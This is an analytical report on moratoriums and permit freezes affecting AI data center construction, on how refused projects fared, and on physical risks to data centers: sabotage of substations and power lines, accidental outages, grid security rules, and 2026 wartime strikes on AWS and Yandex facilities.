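Oregon's pause works more like the one in Texas. The state first stopped data centers on state-owned land, a small share of possible sites. On October 9 it extended the freeze to air permits and water-discharge permits, through July 1, 2027. The extended freeze also applies to private land, where it can stop backup generators as well as gas plants. Barkin and colleagues estimate that 5.7 GW of 2028 capacity would be exposed to a pause even if the less restrictive candidate won every governor's race. Most of that is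 in Ohio and Oregon, where both nominees favored a pause. An election could therefore shorten or lengthen the Texas freeze, but was never likely to end Oregon's.

Loudoun County, Virginia, has more data centers than most countries. On September 18 the trade publication DCD reported that the county's board had voted to pause new data center applications. The county had earlier concluded that Virginia law didn't allow such a pause, so a developer could challenge the vote. DCD also covered the Texas audit in *Abbott halts new Texas data center permits pending ERCOT audit*.

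A statewide pause of a year or so may lead few developers to change their plans. A new data center in Northern Virginia can wait up to seven years for a grid connection. With a wait that long, a company that applied in late 2026 wouldn't have power until the early 2030s, so the pause wouldn't delay its project if it could keep its place in the utility's queue. Existing and approved buildings wouldn't be affected, because the pause covers only new applications.

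Nobody has a firm total for the capacity that the pauses in New York and Loudoun will delay. In October, SemiAnalysis put the delayed capacity at 2.3 GW across all areas with moratoriums, excluding the Texas permit freeze. If that estimate included New York and Loudoun, their combined effect must be smaller. SemiAnalysis expects Texas to have close to 30% of the 62.2 GW it forecasts for the United States in 2028. A freeze there can delay far more capacity than one in New York, even if it ends much sooner, because it applies to the permits that builders need next.

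### Project Jupiter in New Mexico

Project Jupiter, the New Mexico campus that lost its planned pipeline route, is on desert land near Santa Teresa, close to the Texas and Mexican borders. Its intended user is OpenAI's Stargate program. Doña Ana County approved the project quickly. In September 2025, after a long and crowded hearing, its commissioners voted 4 to 1 to issue up to $165 billion in industrial revenue bonds.

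County taxpayers don't owe the bond debt. In a deal like this, the county holds legal title to the project, and the company buys the bonds itself and pays them off through a lease. This arrangement lets the company avoid most property tax. In exchange, the developers offered payments of $12 million a year for 30 years, a total of about $360 million, or roughly 0.2% of the bond amount. Nearby residents had complained for years about arsenic in their drinking water and had little trust in promises about water use. Some sued over the vote with help from an environmental law group.

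Private lenders moved almost as fast as the county. In late 2025, Bloomberg reported that a group of banks would lend about $18 billion for the campus, with Oracle as the tenant. Lenders back such projects largely because the tenant has promised to pay rent, so they settled the financing before the state ruled on the power plants.

The remaining obstacle was power, which the developers planned to generate themselves. This avoided the wait for a grid connection but required air permits and a great deal of gas. Switching from turbines to fuel cells solved much of the air pollution problem, but the gas still had no approved route to the site. SemiAnalysis now expects first power in 2029, about two years after the date Oracle gave investors.

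A delay like that is expensive. If the developers had drawn all $18 billion at 6% interest, they would owe more than $1 billion in interest for each year that the campus earned no rent. They haven't drawn it all, so the real cost is lower, but a builder in this position will pay a great deal for a faster route. Opponents sent thousands of comments to state regulators and formally objected to the pipeline. These efforts targeted approvals that the county didn't control, so opponents didn't have to persuade it to change its vote.

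### Earlier pauses in Singapore and Dublin

It is too early to know where the projects stopped by the 2026 pauses will end up. Two older pauses, both outside the United States, have longer records.

Singapore's government stopped approving new data centers in 2019. By 2020 data centers used about 7% of the country's electricity, and the island has little spare land and few sources of clean power. The government began taking applications again in 2022 through a competition that favored efficient designs, and in July 2023 it awarded about 80 MW to four bidders, including Microsoft and Equinix. In 2024, when the country had about 1.4 GW of data centers running, the government promised at least another 300 MW.

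Developers went to Johor, the Malaysian state across the causeway from Singapore. Johor had about 10 MW of data centers in 2021 and more than 1.3 GW by 2024, counting sites under construction and firm commitments. In three years, companies had planned nearly as much capacity there as Singapore had built in decades. They could still serve Singapore's customers over a short fiber link. Land and electricity were also cheaper in Johor, and the AI boom began in the same years, so some of this growth would have come without the pause. But its suddenness and closeness to the border are hard to explain if the pause played no part.

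Johor then began to refuse projects too. In 2024 the state set up a committee to vet applications, and by that November it had rejected nearly 30% of them. In late 2025 state officials said they would stop approving the designs that use the most water. If the United States follows the same pattern, places that accept projects refused elsewhere will have a few years of fast growth before their residents object.

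In Ireland, limited grid capacity constrained new data centers. In late 2021, the energy regulator told the network companies to assess new data centers by their location, their ability to supply their own power and their willingness to cut demand in a shortage. EirGrid, the national grid operator, then indicated that the Dublin area would have no room for more until about 2028.

Data centers' electricity consumption kept rising despite the limit on new connections, from 14% of Ireland's metered electricity in 2021 to 22% in 2024, according to the Central Statistics Office. It grew by 31% in 2022, 20% in 2023 and 10% in 2024. Such a limit should produce this kind of gradual slowdown, because companies that already had contracts kept filling their buildings. The Irish limit would have appeared to fail after one year, and if Dublin is typical, a pause on new approvals takes two or three years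 to visibly affect the amount of computing.

Some developers in Ireland, like those in Texas, turned to the gas network to power their sites without the electricity grid. In December 2025 the regulator replaced the near-halt with conditions. New data centers must provide generation or storage, on site or nearby, to match the power they request, and meet 80% of their annual demand with new renewable electricity generated in Ireland. The companies that build frontier sites can afford to meet these conditions, though small operators will struggle to.

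### States that still want data centers

Louisiana is the clearest American equivalent of Johor. A 2024 law exempts large data centers from sales tax on their equipment for at least 20 years if they invest $200 million and create 50 jobs. In August 2025 the state's utility commissioners voted 4 to 1 to let Entergy build three gas plants, totaling about 2.3 GW, mainly for Meta's Hyperion campus. Critics objected that Meta's contract runs for 15 years while the plants could last more than 30, which could leave other customers paying for them. Mississippi has been similarly welcoming, letting xAI run turbines for a year without a permit.

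Some states have also taken decisions about data centers away from local governments. West Virginia passed a law in 2025 that stops counties and cities from applying their zoning and noise rules to certain large data centers and the power plants that serve them. This removes the local veto, but residents may then blame the state government at the next election, as Ontario's experience with wind turbines suggests.

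States that welcome data centers can reverse their policies quickly. Texas froze every environmental permit for data centers about ten months after Abbott's "epicenter" remark. Louisiana and Mississippi both elect governors in 2027, and Louisiana also elects its utility commissioners. A company that moves to Louisiana because of the uncertainty in Texas has to guess what Louisiana voters will think in a year, with Hyperion's gas plants still under construction.

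### What happened to refused projects

Refused projects can move, shrink, stop or go ahead on the same land after all. Four well-known cases from 2025 ended in different ways.

| Project | What happened | What came next |
|---|---|---|
| Project Blue, near Tucson, Arizona | The city council ended work on annexation in August | The developer kept the site and changed the cooling |
| Stargate site, Saline Township, Michigan | The township board refused a rezoning in September | The developer sued, the township settled within weeks, and the project went ahead on the same site |
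| Microsoft, Caledonia, Wisconsin | Microsoft withdrew in October after local opposition | The neighboring village of Mount Pleasant approved 15 more Microsoft data centers in January 2026 |
| Google, Indianapolis, Indiana | Google withdrew in September, just before a council vote | The rezoning ended there |

The Michigan case is the most discouraging for opponents. The campus will need about 1.4 GW, making it one of the largest in the country. The developer, Related Digital, argued that the township was illegally excluding a lawful use of land, and the small township could not afford to lose the case. The settlement provided about $14 million for farmland preservation, fire services and other local purposes. State regulators approved the campus's power supply contracts in December 2025.

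Microsoft appears to have moved its Caledonia project to Mount Pleasant, a village that already knew the company as the home of its Fairwater campus. But Microsoft may have wanted both sites, in which case the withdrawal from Caledonia reduced its plans and the later approval in Mount Pleasant would have come anyway. Outsiders can rarely tell which happened, because companies don't publish the total capacity they intend to build in a region.

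None of the four projects clearly shrank. Nexus Hubbard would be a better example if it can't expand beyond 490 MW. Its case suggests the risk of ending up with a smaller project is greatest for a company that builds in phases and has permits only for the first phase.

These four cases are a poor guide to how often refused projects survive, because all were prominent and at least three had a very large company behind them. A developer with no tenant and an option on a single farm has much less reason to fight a lawsuit or redesign its cooling, and most of the withdrawals that trackers count probably come from developers like that. But the prominent cases matter most for frontier compute, and in three of these four the refusal did not keep the company from building on the same land or next door.

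### The federal response

Proposals for a national pause have come mainly from the left. In December 2025 more than 200 environmental and community groups asked Congress to halt new data centers, and Senator Bernie Sanders called for a moratorium the same month. In March 2026 Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced a bill to stop construction of new AI data centers until Congress passes protections for workers, consumers and the environment. Companies could not avoid a national pause by moving to another state, but they could still build abroad, as they did in Johor. The bill would need the signature of a president whose policy is to speed up construction.

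President Trump's main order on data centers, from July 2025, tells agencies to shorten environmental reviews for those that need more than 100 MW and to make federal land available for them. The Energy Department picked four of its own sites, in Idaho, Tennessee, Kentucky and South Carolina, and asked developers for proposals. In October, the Air Force offered about 3,100 acres at five bases.

The administration has been more cautious about overriding the states. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and asked for a federal bill to override them. But under the order, the bill should not override state laws on data center infrastructure, apart from general permitting reforms. FERC also deferred to state authority when it rejected most of PJM's plan for large customers.

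A data center on an Energy Department site is largely exempt from county zoning, and neighbors can't put it to a local referendum. But it still needs a state air permit for its turbines or generators and a connection from a state-regulated utility. Texas suspended both kinds of approval in 2026, so a data center on federal land there would have had to wait too.

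## Records of attacks on substations and power lines

Once a data center has its permits, neighbors have few legal ways to stop it. An attacker can still cut power to a site that relies on the grid, without entering the building, by damaging the substation or line that feeds it. Most of the evidence on such attacks comes from towns, a car factory and an airport. The record of attacks on data centers themselves is separate and shorter.

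### How many incidents utilities report

American utilities must report emergencies to the Department of Energy on Form DOE-417. The department's *Electric Emergency Incident and Disturbance Report* gives the deadlines. A utility has one hour to report a physical attack that causes a major interruption, six hours to report one that could affect reliability, and until about the end of the next business day to report other suspected deliberate damage, a physical threat or suspicious activity.

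Journalists and researchers add up these reports each year. WSOC-TV, a Charlotte television station, published the totals for 2020 to 2022. The 2023 total comes from a POLITICO analysis in *Tensions at home and abroad pose growing threat to US grid* (Morehouse, 2024), which E&E News also carried. The western figures come from *State of the Interconnection 2025* (WECC, 2025), the annual review by the body that oversees grid reliability in the West.

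| Year | Reports, whole United States | Reports, western grid |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 96 | – |
| 2021 | 91 | – |
| 2022 | 163 | – |
| 2023 | 185 | 107 |
| 2024 | No comparable total | 220 |

The national total of reports doubled between 2021 and 2023, but most don't describe an attack. Axios' *Attacks on power grid raise alarm among top officials* (2023) breaks down the 163 reports for 2022 into 80 of vandalism, 57 of suspicious activity, 25 of physical attacks and one of sabotage. Suspicious activity can mean that someone photographed a substation.

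Very few incidents cut off anyone's power. The electricity industry's information-sharing center, E-ISAC, received more than 2,800 reports of physical threats in 2023. Manny Cancel, its chief executive at the time, told reporters that about 3% had any effect on the grid, which would be roughly 85 incidents. WECC found that much less than 1% of the 2024 incidents in the West belonged in E-ISAC's most serious category.

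Outages from attacks are small compared with those from bad weather. The incidents of 2022 affected about 90,000 customers in total, according to Insurance Journal's *Attacks on U.S. Power Grids Rose to All-Time High in 2022* (2023), and a single attack in North Carolina accounts for half of those customers. One winter storm in January 2025 cut off more than 300,000 customers. Power Magazine sorts 15 major blackouts of 2025 into seven kinds of cause, which include extreme weather and control system faults but not deliberate attack.

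### How the reporting rules distort the trend

Some of the increase comes from better reporting. E-ISAC's count rose by more than 1,000 in 2023. A spokesperson for the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which runs the center and writes the grid's reliability standards, said the rise was largely due to members sharing more information. She said it did not necessarily mean the risk had grown.

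Reports in the West more than doubled in 2024, but WECC attributes most of the increase to minor incidents reported by a single company. The 113 additional reports equal about 60% of the national total for 2023, so most of the apparent surge in attacks in the 2024 national total reflects that company's reporting.

The reporting rules can also obscure incidents. Utilities categorize each one themselves, and whether they report vandalism or a physical attack depends on what they think the culprit intended. Reporting to E-ISAC is voluntary. A company that operates a data center but no large power plant doesn't appear to have to file a DOE-417, so federal records could miss damage to its own electrical equipment. The form does cover companies with 300 MW or more of generation dedicated to particular customers, which probably includes operators of the biggest on-site gas plants.

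Official totals differ. POLITICO counted 185 reports in 2023, while the Kansas Legislative Research Department's *Grid Security* (2024) cites at least 175. The campaigner Michael Mabee found a much larger gap between public reports and NERC's annual reviews. His *Electric Disturbance Events* (2019) covers every public report from January 2010 to May 2019 and counts 578 physical attacks among 1,766 disturbances. Utilities had used at least 24 different labels for them, and he could find no cause for 18% of the disturbances. Over the same years, NERC's reviews mentioned one physical incident that cut off customers, with a loss of about 20 MW.

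NERC counted losses of power on the high-voltage system, while Mabee counted every report of damage, whether or not it caused an outage. That difference would explain most of the gap between their counts, which Mabee sees as a sign that NERC is covering up the problem. It doesn't explain why NERC's review of 2013 left out physical attacks entirely, even though an attack disabled a major California substation that year.

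These records indicate that physical incidents probably became more common after 2021, though nobody can measure the increase well. The outages they caused stayed rare and local. In December 2025, Cancel's successor, Michael Ball, told a House subcommittee that the effects of physical attacks had so far been localized and that E-ISAC knew of no specific, credible and imminent threat to the grid (Ball 2025, *Testimony of Michael Ball*).

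### Four American cases

The best-known cases differ in almost every respect, including whether an attack took place at all.

| Case | Motive | Customers who lost power | Time to recovery | In court |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metcalf, California, April 2013 | Unknown | Almost none | 27 days to repair the substation | Nobody charged |
| Moore County, North Carolina, December 2022 | Unknown | 45,000 | 4 days | Nobody charged two years later |
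| Baltimore plot, February 2023 | White supremacist | None, stopped in advance | – | 18 and 20 years in prison |
| Nashville plot, November 2024 | White supremacist, according to prosecutors | None, stopped in advance | – | One man charged |
| Tesla plant near Berlin, March 2024 | Far left, anti-Tesla | Thousands of households and the plant | About a week for the plant | No conviction by January 2026 |
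| Southeast Berlin, September 2025 | Far left, anti-technology and anti-military | 50,000 | About 2.5 days | No conviction by January 2026 |
| Southwest Berlin, January 2026 | Far left, anti-fossil-fuel | 45,000 households, over 2,000 businesses | 4 days | Federal terrorism investigation |

The Metcalf attack did the most damage to equipment but affected customers the least. The attackers damaged 17 transformers at a substation that helps supply Silicon Valley, at a cost of more than $15 million, but the utility avoided a blackout by rerouting power and asking nearby plants to generate more. Jon Wellinghoff, who chaired FERC at the time, later called it the most significant incident of domestic terrorism ever to involve the US grid, according to Power Magazine. The FBI said it had found no evidence of terrorism, and the disagreement remains unresolved because no one has been arrested.

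The Moore County attack did less damage but had much worse consequences. Two substations failed on a cold weekend, and about 45,000 customers lost power for up to four days. An 87-year-old woman died after her oxygen machine stopped, and the state medical examiner blamed the attack. The local network had no spare route to carry the load, and this mattered more than the number of transformers hit.

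The FBI stopped the Baltimore plot before it caused any damage. Brandon Russell, who founded the neo-Nazi group Atomwaffen Division, and Sarah Beth Clendaniel planned to black out the city, hoping to set off a wider collapse. Clendaniel pleaded guilty and received 18 years. A jury convicted Russell in February 2025, and he received the maximum sentence of 20 years. In a similar case in Nashville, federal agents had been in contact with Skyler Philippi for months before they arrested him in November 2024, and prosecutors charged him with trying to destroy an energy facility.

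Court records are a skewed sample of attackers because people who tell strangers about their plans are the easiest to catch. The FBI had informants or undercover agents close to the suspects in Baltimore and Nashville, while whoever attacked Metcalf and Moore County apparently kept quiet. Prosecutors do sometimes solve attacks after they happen. For example, two men admitted cutting power to thousands of customers near Tacoma, Washington, on Christmas Day 2022 to commit a burglary. But nobody knows how often this happens, since the Department of Energy doesn't track which incidents lead to charges.

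Most ideologically motivated cases in the United States involve the far right. *From Earth Liberation to Accelerationism*, a history of fifty years of infrastructure terrorism published by the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, cites 13 white supremacists whom federal prosecutors charged with planning attacks on the energy sector between 2016 and 2022. Such extremists want general disorder, so they don't particularly care whether a blackout reaches a data center. Environmental extremists, whom the history also covers, have more often had a grievance against a company or an industry. In Germany, people with this kind of grievance stopped production at a factory.

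### Tesla's plant near Berlin

Tesla's only European car plant is in Grünheide, a small town in the forest southeast of Berlin. It opened in March 2022 on a 300-hectare site that partly overlaps a drinking water protection zone. Silicon UK's *Tesla Berlin factory arson attack claimed by leftwing group* describes environmental opposition during the plant's construction. The dispute intensified when Tesla asked to clear more forest for a rail depot and storage. In a non-binding vote in February 2024, nearly two thirds of voting residents rejected the plan, and activists then built a camp of tree houses in the woods.

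As in many data center disputes, a very large company wanted to expand quickly, residents worried about water and woodland, and the people who voted against the plan had no power to stop it.

Early on March 5, 2024, somebody set fire to part of the power line that supplied Tesla's Gigafactory in Germany. Production stopped and Tesla evacuated about 12,000 workers. The fire also cut power to thousands of nearby households, according to DW's *Tesla sabotage in Germany* (2024), or tens of thousands of residents, according to The Berliner's *Arson attack halts production at Tesla Gigafactory*. A far-left group calling itself Vulkangruppe, or Volcano Group, claimed responsibility the same day. In a letter quoted by TRT World, the group said it wanted "the biggest possible blackout of the Gigafactory".

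The plant resumed production around March 13, DW reported, so it was down for about eight days. Plant manager Andre Thierig expected to lose more than 1,000 cars a day and put the damage in the "high nine-digit euro range", according to Michigan Public's *Tesla evacuates its Germany plant. Musk blames 'eco-terrorists' for suspected arson* (2024).

That estimate looks too high. DW gives prices starting at about €45,000 a car, so 1,000 cars a day for eight days comes to roughly €360 million in sales. The lost profit would be smaller, because Tesla did not use up the steel and batteries for those cars, and a factory can make up some output later. The 8,000 unbuilt cars were about 2% of Tesla's worldwide production that quarter. A few weeks earlier, attacks on shipping in the Red Sea had delayed parts and stopped most production at the same plant for two weeks, longer than the arson did.

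The attack also harmed the local campaigners' cause. Myles (2024) reports in *Tesla Halts German Gigafactory Production After Arson Attack* that environmentalists who opposed the expansion denied any part in the attack. There is no public evidence that they were involved. But for several days, politicians and the press talked about terrorism instead of groundwater, and German officials called for a tough response.

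In May 2024 the local council approved a smaller version of the expansion, which gave Tesla most of what it wanted but spared about half the forest it had planned to clear. Tesla had started to revise the plan after the residents' vote, so the vote probably did more to protect the forest than the fire, which delayed Tesla by about a week.

The criminal case has gone slowly. DW's *Germany* (2024) reports that state prosecutors in Frankfurt an der Oder opened an investigation within two days. Federal prosecutors soon took it over, but no one had been convicted by January 2026, when another letter signed "Volcano Group" appeared. Anyone can use that name, so the signature alone doesn't prove that the same people were responsible.

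A similar eight-day outage at a 1 GW data center would be expensive but would lose little computing. If the site cost $40 billion and its equipment lasted five years on average, each idle day would waste about $22 million, and eight days about $175 million. The site would lose about a quarter of a GW-month of computing. An eight-month zoning delay at the same site would lose 8 GW-months, about thirty times as much.

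The Tesla case shows that someone with a grudge against a company can stop its factory by attacking a power line that the company doesn't own or guard. It also shows that a few opponents of a project may act on their own, whatever the organized campaigners want. Both points also apply to companies that don't make cars.

### Berlin's two blackouts

Two later arsons hit Berlin itself. In September 2025 a fire on power lines in the southeast of the city cut off about 50,000 customers, including the Adlershof technology park, for around two and a half days. An anonymous letter said the park was the target and accused companies there of working for the arms industry. The attackers were targeting particular companies, as in Grünheide, but their neighbors lost power too.

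The January 2026 attack was worse because it came during a freeze. On January 3, a fire near a gas power station in Lichterfelde cut off power to 45,000 households. DW's *Berlin blackout* (2026) describes cold apartments, dark streets, disrupted trains and widespread internet outages. The grid company expected repairs to last until January 8 and restored supply in stages. By midday on January 6 it had reconnected all 74 affected care facilities, but 24,700 households still had no power, according to Stromnetz Berlin's *Power supply restored to more households and businesses* (2026). The last customers got power back on January 7, which made this the city's longest outage since 1945, according to *2026 arson attack on the Berlin power grid*.

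A letter signed by the Volcano Group said the group was attacking "the fossil fuel economy". Some press accounts also list AI among its complaints. DW (2026) reports that federal prosecutors opened an investigation on suspicion of membership in a terrorist organization, sabotage and arson.

Ball told Congress about sabotage in France as well, a series of incidents over two days in May 2025 for which two anarchist groups claimed credit. IEEE Spectrum's *Rising Attacks on Power Grids Push Utilities to Prepare* quotes Danielle Russo of the Center for Grid Security, part of a US energy policy group, who says that countries not in direct conflict are seeing more physical attacks on their energy infrastructure. Her organization campaigns for more spending on grid security. Neither source gives a count for Europe to compare with the American totals.

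### The Heathrow fire

Accidents can do as much harm as sabotage. Late on March 20, 2025, a transformer caught fire at the North Hyde substation in west London, which supplied part of Heathrow Airport. Heathrow closed for most of the next day. Airlines cancelled or diverted about 1,300 flights, disrupting the journeys of more than 270,000 passengers. Nearly 67,000 other customers lost power, though most had it back by the morning.

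Counterterrorism police led the early inquiry because of the airport's importance, but found nothing suspicious. Britain's grid operator, NESO, traced the fire to moisture in a component. Engineers had recorded a warning sign in 2018, but the substation's owner, National Grid, did not act on it.

Heathrow was connected to two other substations that could have carried its load. But to switch to them, the airport had to reconfigure its internal network and restart its systems, which took many hours. Its emergency generators worked as designed, but they were meant to power only safety systems such as runway lights, not the whole airport.

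Tesla's plant lost about eight days and Heathrow less than one because Heathrow could get power from elsewhere while Tesla had to wait for repairs, not because the causes of the damage differed. A second grid connection protects a data center against moisture, storms and arson alike, provided the company has practiced switching to it. The company can therefore decide that the connection is worth having without knowing how likely sabotage is.

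### The rules for guarding substations

The Metcalf attack led to CIP-014, the main American rule on physical protection of the grid. On March 7, 2014, FERC ordered NERC to write the standard. It requires owners of high-voltage lines to identify the substations whose loss could make the wider grid unstable or cause a cascade of failures. According to Mejia's *Physical Security*, an explainer from the body that enforces the standard in Texas, the owner must then evaluate the threats to each of those substations, then write and carry out a security plan. Regulators made these two duties a priority for their checks in 2026.

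CIP-014 is meant to protect the grid as a whole, not individual customers. The Moore County outage didn't spread, so substations like the ones attacked there would not meet the standard's test for coverage, though 45,000 customers depended on them. A substation that serves one data center campus might not meet it either, even if the campus cost tens of billions of dollars.

After the Moore County attack, FERC told NERC in December 2022 to review its physical security standard, CIP-014. NERC found that companies were assessing their substations inconsistently, according to *Summary of Proposed Reliability Standard CIP-014-4* (2026), a notice from Ontario's grid operator, IESO. The revision is meant to make the assessments consistent by giving every company the same criteria. A June 2025 draft, NERC's *CIP-014-4* (2025), would require each owner to repeat the assessment at least every 36 months.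 NERC's board adopted the revision on June 17, 2026, and NERC petitioned for approval on July 28.

The proposal was finished three and a half years after FERC's directive, more than twice the time it takes to build a data center. The change is also narrower than some people wanted. FERC had earlier turned down a request for new physical security standards, and panelists at a joint FERC and NERC conference opposed mandatory minimum protection for critical sites, according to RTO Insider's *CIP-014*. Their position has some merit, since the United States has tens of thousands of substations, customers would pay for the added protection, and about 97% of reported incidents have no effect on the grid.

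An AI company can pay the utility to better protect the one or two substations it depends on, without waiting for the rule. The cost would be a very small part of a frontier site's budget. PG&E, which owns the Metcalf substation, planned to spend about $100 million over three years on security at its most important substations.

### Replacing a transformer

Getting new equipment can be the slowest part of a recovery. Large transformers are built to order, weigh up to several hundred tons and come from a few factories. HSToday's *Interdependency*, an article on how data centers and utilities depend on each other, cites a 2025 estimate by the consultancy Wood Mackenzie that delivery of high-voltage transformers and gas turbines can take two to five years.

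None of the outages in the table lasted nearly that long. At Metcalf, crews had the substation working again in 27 days, and Berlin's grid company needed only a few days each time. Utilities keep spares, lend them to one another through sharing programs, and bring in mobile units for smaller substations. They can also often reroute power around the damage, as PG&E did at Metcalf.

These remedies suit a town better than an AI campus. A mobile transformer can supply a few tens of megawatts, which is a large part of Moore County's demand but only a few percent of a 1 GW site's. A campus that size normally has several transformers and can keep running on the ones that still work. But if it lost half its supply for a year while waiting for replacements, it would lose 6 GW-months of computing, nearly as much as in the eight-month zoning delay. Nothing like this has happened, so the record can't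 show how likely it is.

AI companies are partly responsible for the wait for transformers, because they are among the biggest new buyers. They are also well placed to shorten it. Ordering one spare transformer with the rest costs a developer a few million dollars and helps protect a site worth billions.

### Backup and on-site power

Most data centers have batteries that carry the load for a few minutes while diesel generators start. These systems work reliably enough that grid operators have begun to worry about how the switch to backup power affects the grid. In July 2024, after a fault on a transmission line in Northern Virginia, data centers drawing about 1,500 MW switched to their own backup power almost at once. A NERC review found that the grid had to cope with the sudden loss of that demand. Ball also warned Congress that a large data center suddenly disconnecting could affect grid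 reliability.

Diesel generators work well for an outage of a few hours but poorly for one that lasts a week. A generator burns roughly 0.27 liters per kWh. A 1 GW site uses 24 million kWh a day, so it would need about 6.5 million liters of fuel, or 170 tanker trucks, each day. Few sites could get that much fuel every day for the eight days that Tesla's plant was down.

After a power outage, a company can resume training a model from its last saved copy, losing minutes or hours of work plus the time without power. During the outage, it can send users' requests to another data center if it has room there. Builders can therefore save money by installing less backup power at a training site, but this leaves the site more exposed to a long outage.

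On-site gas turbines give much stronger protection because they can run for as long as they have gas. Stargate's Abilene campus should draw about 1,000 to 1,240 MW in total, including cooling, so its planned 1,180 MW of turbines could power most or all of it if the grid connection failed.

A blackout on the Texas grid won't cut power to Nexus Hubbard, Anthropic's off-grid campus, but the campus can't draw on the grid if its own engines or their gas supply fail. Having both grid and on-site power is safest, and it requires a grid connection and an air permit.

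Local opposition therefore affects how well a site can withstand an attack. The Texas permit freeze held up backup generators, and the NAACP is fighting turbines that make Colossus 2 less dependent on the Memphis grid. A company that gives up its turbines to satisfy its neighbors relies more on lines and substations that someone else has to guard.

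## Attacks on data centers and threats against people involved

Military attacks caused nearly all the known physical damage to data centers in 2026. Individuals have very rarely tried to burn or bomb one, and intimidation in American disputes over data centers has mostly targeted local officials. The risks a company has to consider therefore vary by location, from threats against the people who vote on its project in Indiana to missiles in Abu Dhabi.

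### Iranian strikes on Amazon in the Gulf

Data centers were military targets before 2026, but wartime attacks on them became common only that year. Microsoft reported that Ukrainian government data centers were among Russia's first cruise missile targets in 2022, according to *The environmental risks from attacks on data centres* (2026) by CEOBS, a British charity that studies war's effects on the environment. CEOBS cites an estimate of 27 wartime attacks by October 17, 2026, and calls it conservative.

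Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, was the first big commercial operator to be hit. In early March, soon after the Iran war began, Iranian drones struck two AWS data centers in the United Arab Emirates and damaged another in Bahrain, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine’s Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk*. AWS reported structural damage, power loss, and water damage from firefighting.

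AWS groups its data centers in each region into "availability zones" that are meant to fail independently. On September 15, after six months of work, the company said it was "unable to restore access" to anything stored only in one of its three UAE zones. Its Bahrain region was effectively offline (Haranas, 2026, *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*). The losses were therefore wider than the first accounts of three damaged buildings implied. AWS said it was replacing the equipment and would give an update "in the coming months", but set no date.

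Most customers had already moved to other regions, using backups or copying data they could still reach. The strikes interrupted their service and cost them some money, while Amazon lost the use of the sites for much longer.

### Ukrainian strikes on Yandex

In October, Ukraine hit three of Yandex's six main data centers in four days. Yandex runs Russia's main search engine, along with taxis, payments, maps and a large cloud business. A few days later, Ukraine struck a data center that Sberbank, Russia's largest bank, was still building. Ukraine called the Yandex strikes a response to Russian attacks on Ukrainian data centers, according to Meduza's *Ukraine knocked out key Yandex data centers* (2026).

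| Site | Date in 2026 | Immediate damage | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWS, UAE | Early March | Two data centers hit | Data in one of three zones lost, work on the other two unfinished in mid-September |
| AWS, Bahrain | Early March | One data center damaged, according to early accounts | Whole region offline in mid-September |
| Yandex, Sasovo | October 8 | Shut down | See below |
| Yandex, Kaluga | October 9 | Several modules disabled | See below |
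| Yandex, Vladimir region | October 11 | Shut down | See below |
| Sberbank | Week of October 12 | Struck during construction | No public figure |

After the first strike, traffic on Yandex's network fell to about 70% of normal, and nobody was reported hurt (Antoniuk, 2026, *Major Yandex data center in Russia hit by Ukrainian drone strike*). Yandex shares fell about 4% after the second strike, according to Meduza's *Several modules of Yandex's data center in Russia completely knocked out* (2026). By the third strike, Russians were having trouble calling a taxi, paying for things and reading their email. Banks, shops and news sites that rented space from Yandex also went down. Meduza's *Ukrainian drone strikes have plunged Russia's internet into crisis* says that the company had regularly practiced running without one of its six sites, which prepared it for a fire or a power failure but not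 for a war.

Yandex recovered its data faster than AWS did. By November 10 it had restored about 97% of the affected cloud customers' data and given up on the rest, according to The Moscow Times' *Nearly 3% of Cloud Customer Data Permanently Lost After Drone Strikes* (2026). The company said customers who had turned on automatic backups lost nothing. In early December it reported that users could again reach 99.99% of the files on its consumer storage service, according to *«Яндекс» рассказал, как проходило восстановление после атак ВСУ на ЦОДы* (Vedomosti, 2026). These are Yandex's own figures for data recovery. The company has not said when the two closed sites will reopen.

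### What the strikes did to AI computing

Accounts conflict on whether Ukrainian strikes damaged the three supercomputers on which Yandex trained its language models. Computing specialists interviewed in mid-October thought fire and smoke had probably seriously damaged all three, and that replacing ruined Nvidia chips could take Russia years (Meduza, *Ukrainian strikes on Yandex’s data centers could set back Russia’s AI development*, 2026). On October 26, Yandex said that the machines were undamaged and that it had removed them and was setting them up at new sites (Meduza, *Yandex moves all three of its supercomputers to new site*, 2026).

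Yandex has an interest in reassuring customers and investors, and no independent party has inspected the machines. But the specialists inferred the damage from outside. Even if Yandex is right, the computers were out of use for at least two weeks, and longer if the new sites needed work.

Yandex's machines are also tiny by current standards. When the company announced them in 2021, they had about 3,800 Nvidia A100 chips in total, which need roughly 3 MW including their servers. Colossus 2 has about 400 times as much power. A company can truck 3 MW of equipment to another hall, but moving the chips from a 1 GW site would require a gigawatt of unused data center capacity elsewhere, which no company has.

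The Council on Foreign Relations expects the Yandex strikes to have minimal effect on the global AI race, because Russia was already years behind. That seems right, and the same holds for the Gulf strikes, which mostly hit ordinary cloud services. No army has yet struck any of the very large sites that account for most frontier compute. The Yandex strikes matter more to Russia. They added to existing shortages of chips and electricity, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia’s AI Ambitions Take a Hit With Ukrainian Data Center Strikes* (2026).

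### Why armies choose these targets

Iran's Revolutionary Guard said it attacked Amazon because the company supports the US military. In March it also listed offices and facilities linked to 18 American technology companies, including Microsoft, Oracle and Intel, as legitimate targets. *Why Gulf data centers became deliberate targets in Iran War* (2026), published in Responsible Statecraft, the magazine of a think tank that favors military restraint, argues that the US government helped make the Gulf's commercial data centers targets by using them for military purposes.

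Iran also has a simpler economic motive. It can't match American firepower, so it has tried to make the war expensive for the other side by hitting refineries, oil exports and tourist attractions. CNN's *AI data centers have become sitting ducks in the Iran war* (2026) describes data centers as a natural addition to these targets. Data centers cost billions, and much of the Gulf states' planning for life after oil depended on them.

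Retaliation and disruption both seem to have mattered to Ukraine. Phillips O'Brien, a historian of strategy, thinks the results will encourage imitators. In *Targeting Data Centers As An Effective Tool Of War* (OBrien 2026), he predicts that states will come to regard data centers as legitimate strategic targets and attack them even in conflicts short of war. This is a forecast of how states will behave, not a claim that such attacks are legal.

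### What the law of war says

The law of armed conflict has no special category for data centers. Its main text is the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, which Russia and Ukraine have ratified. Iran, Israel and the United States have not, but lawyers generally treat its core rules as customary law that binds everyone.

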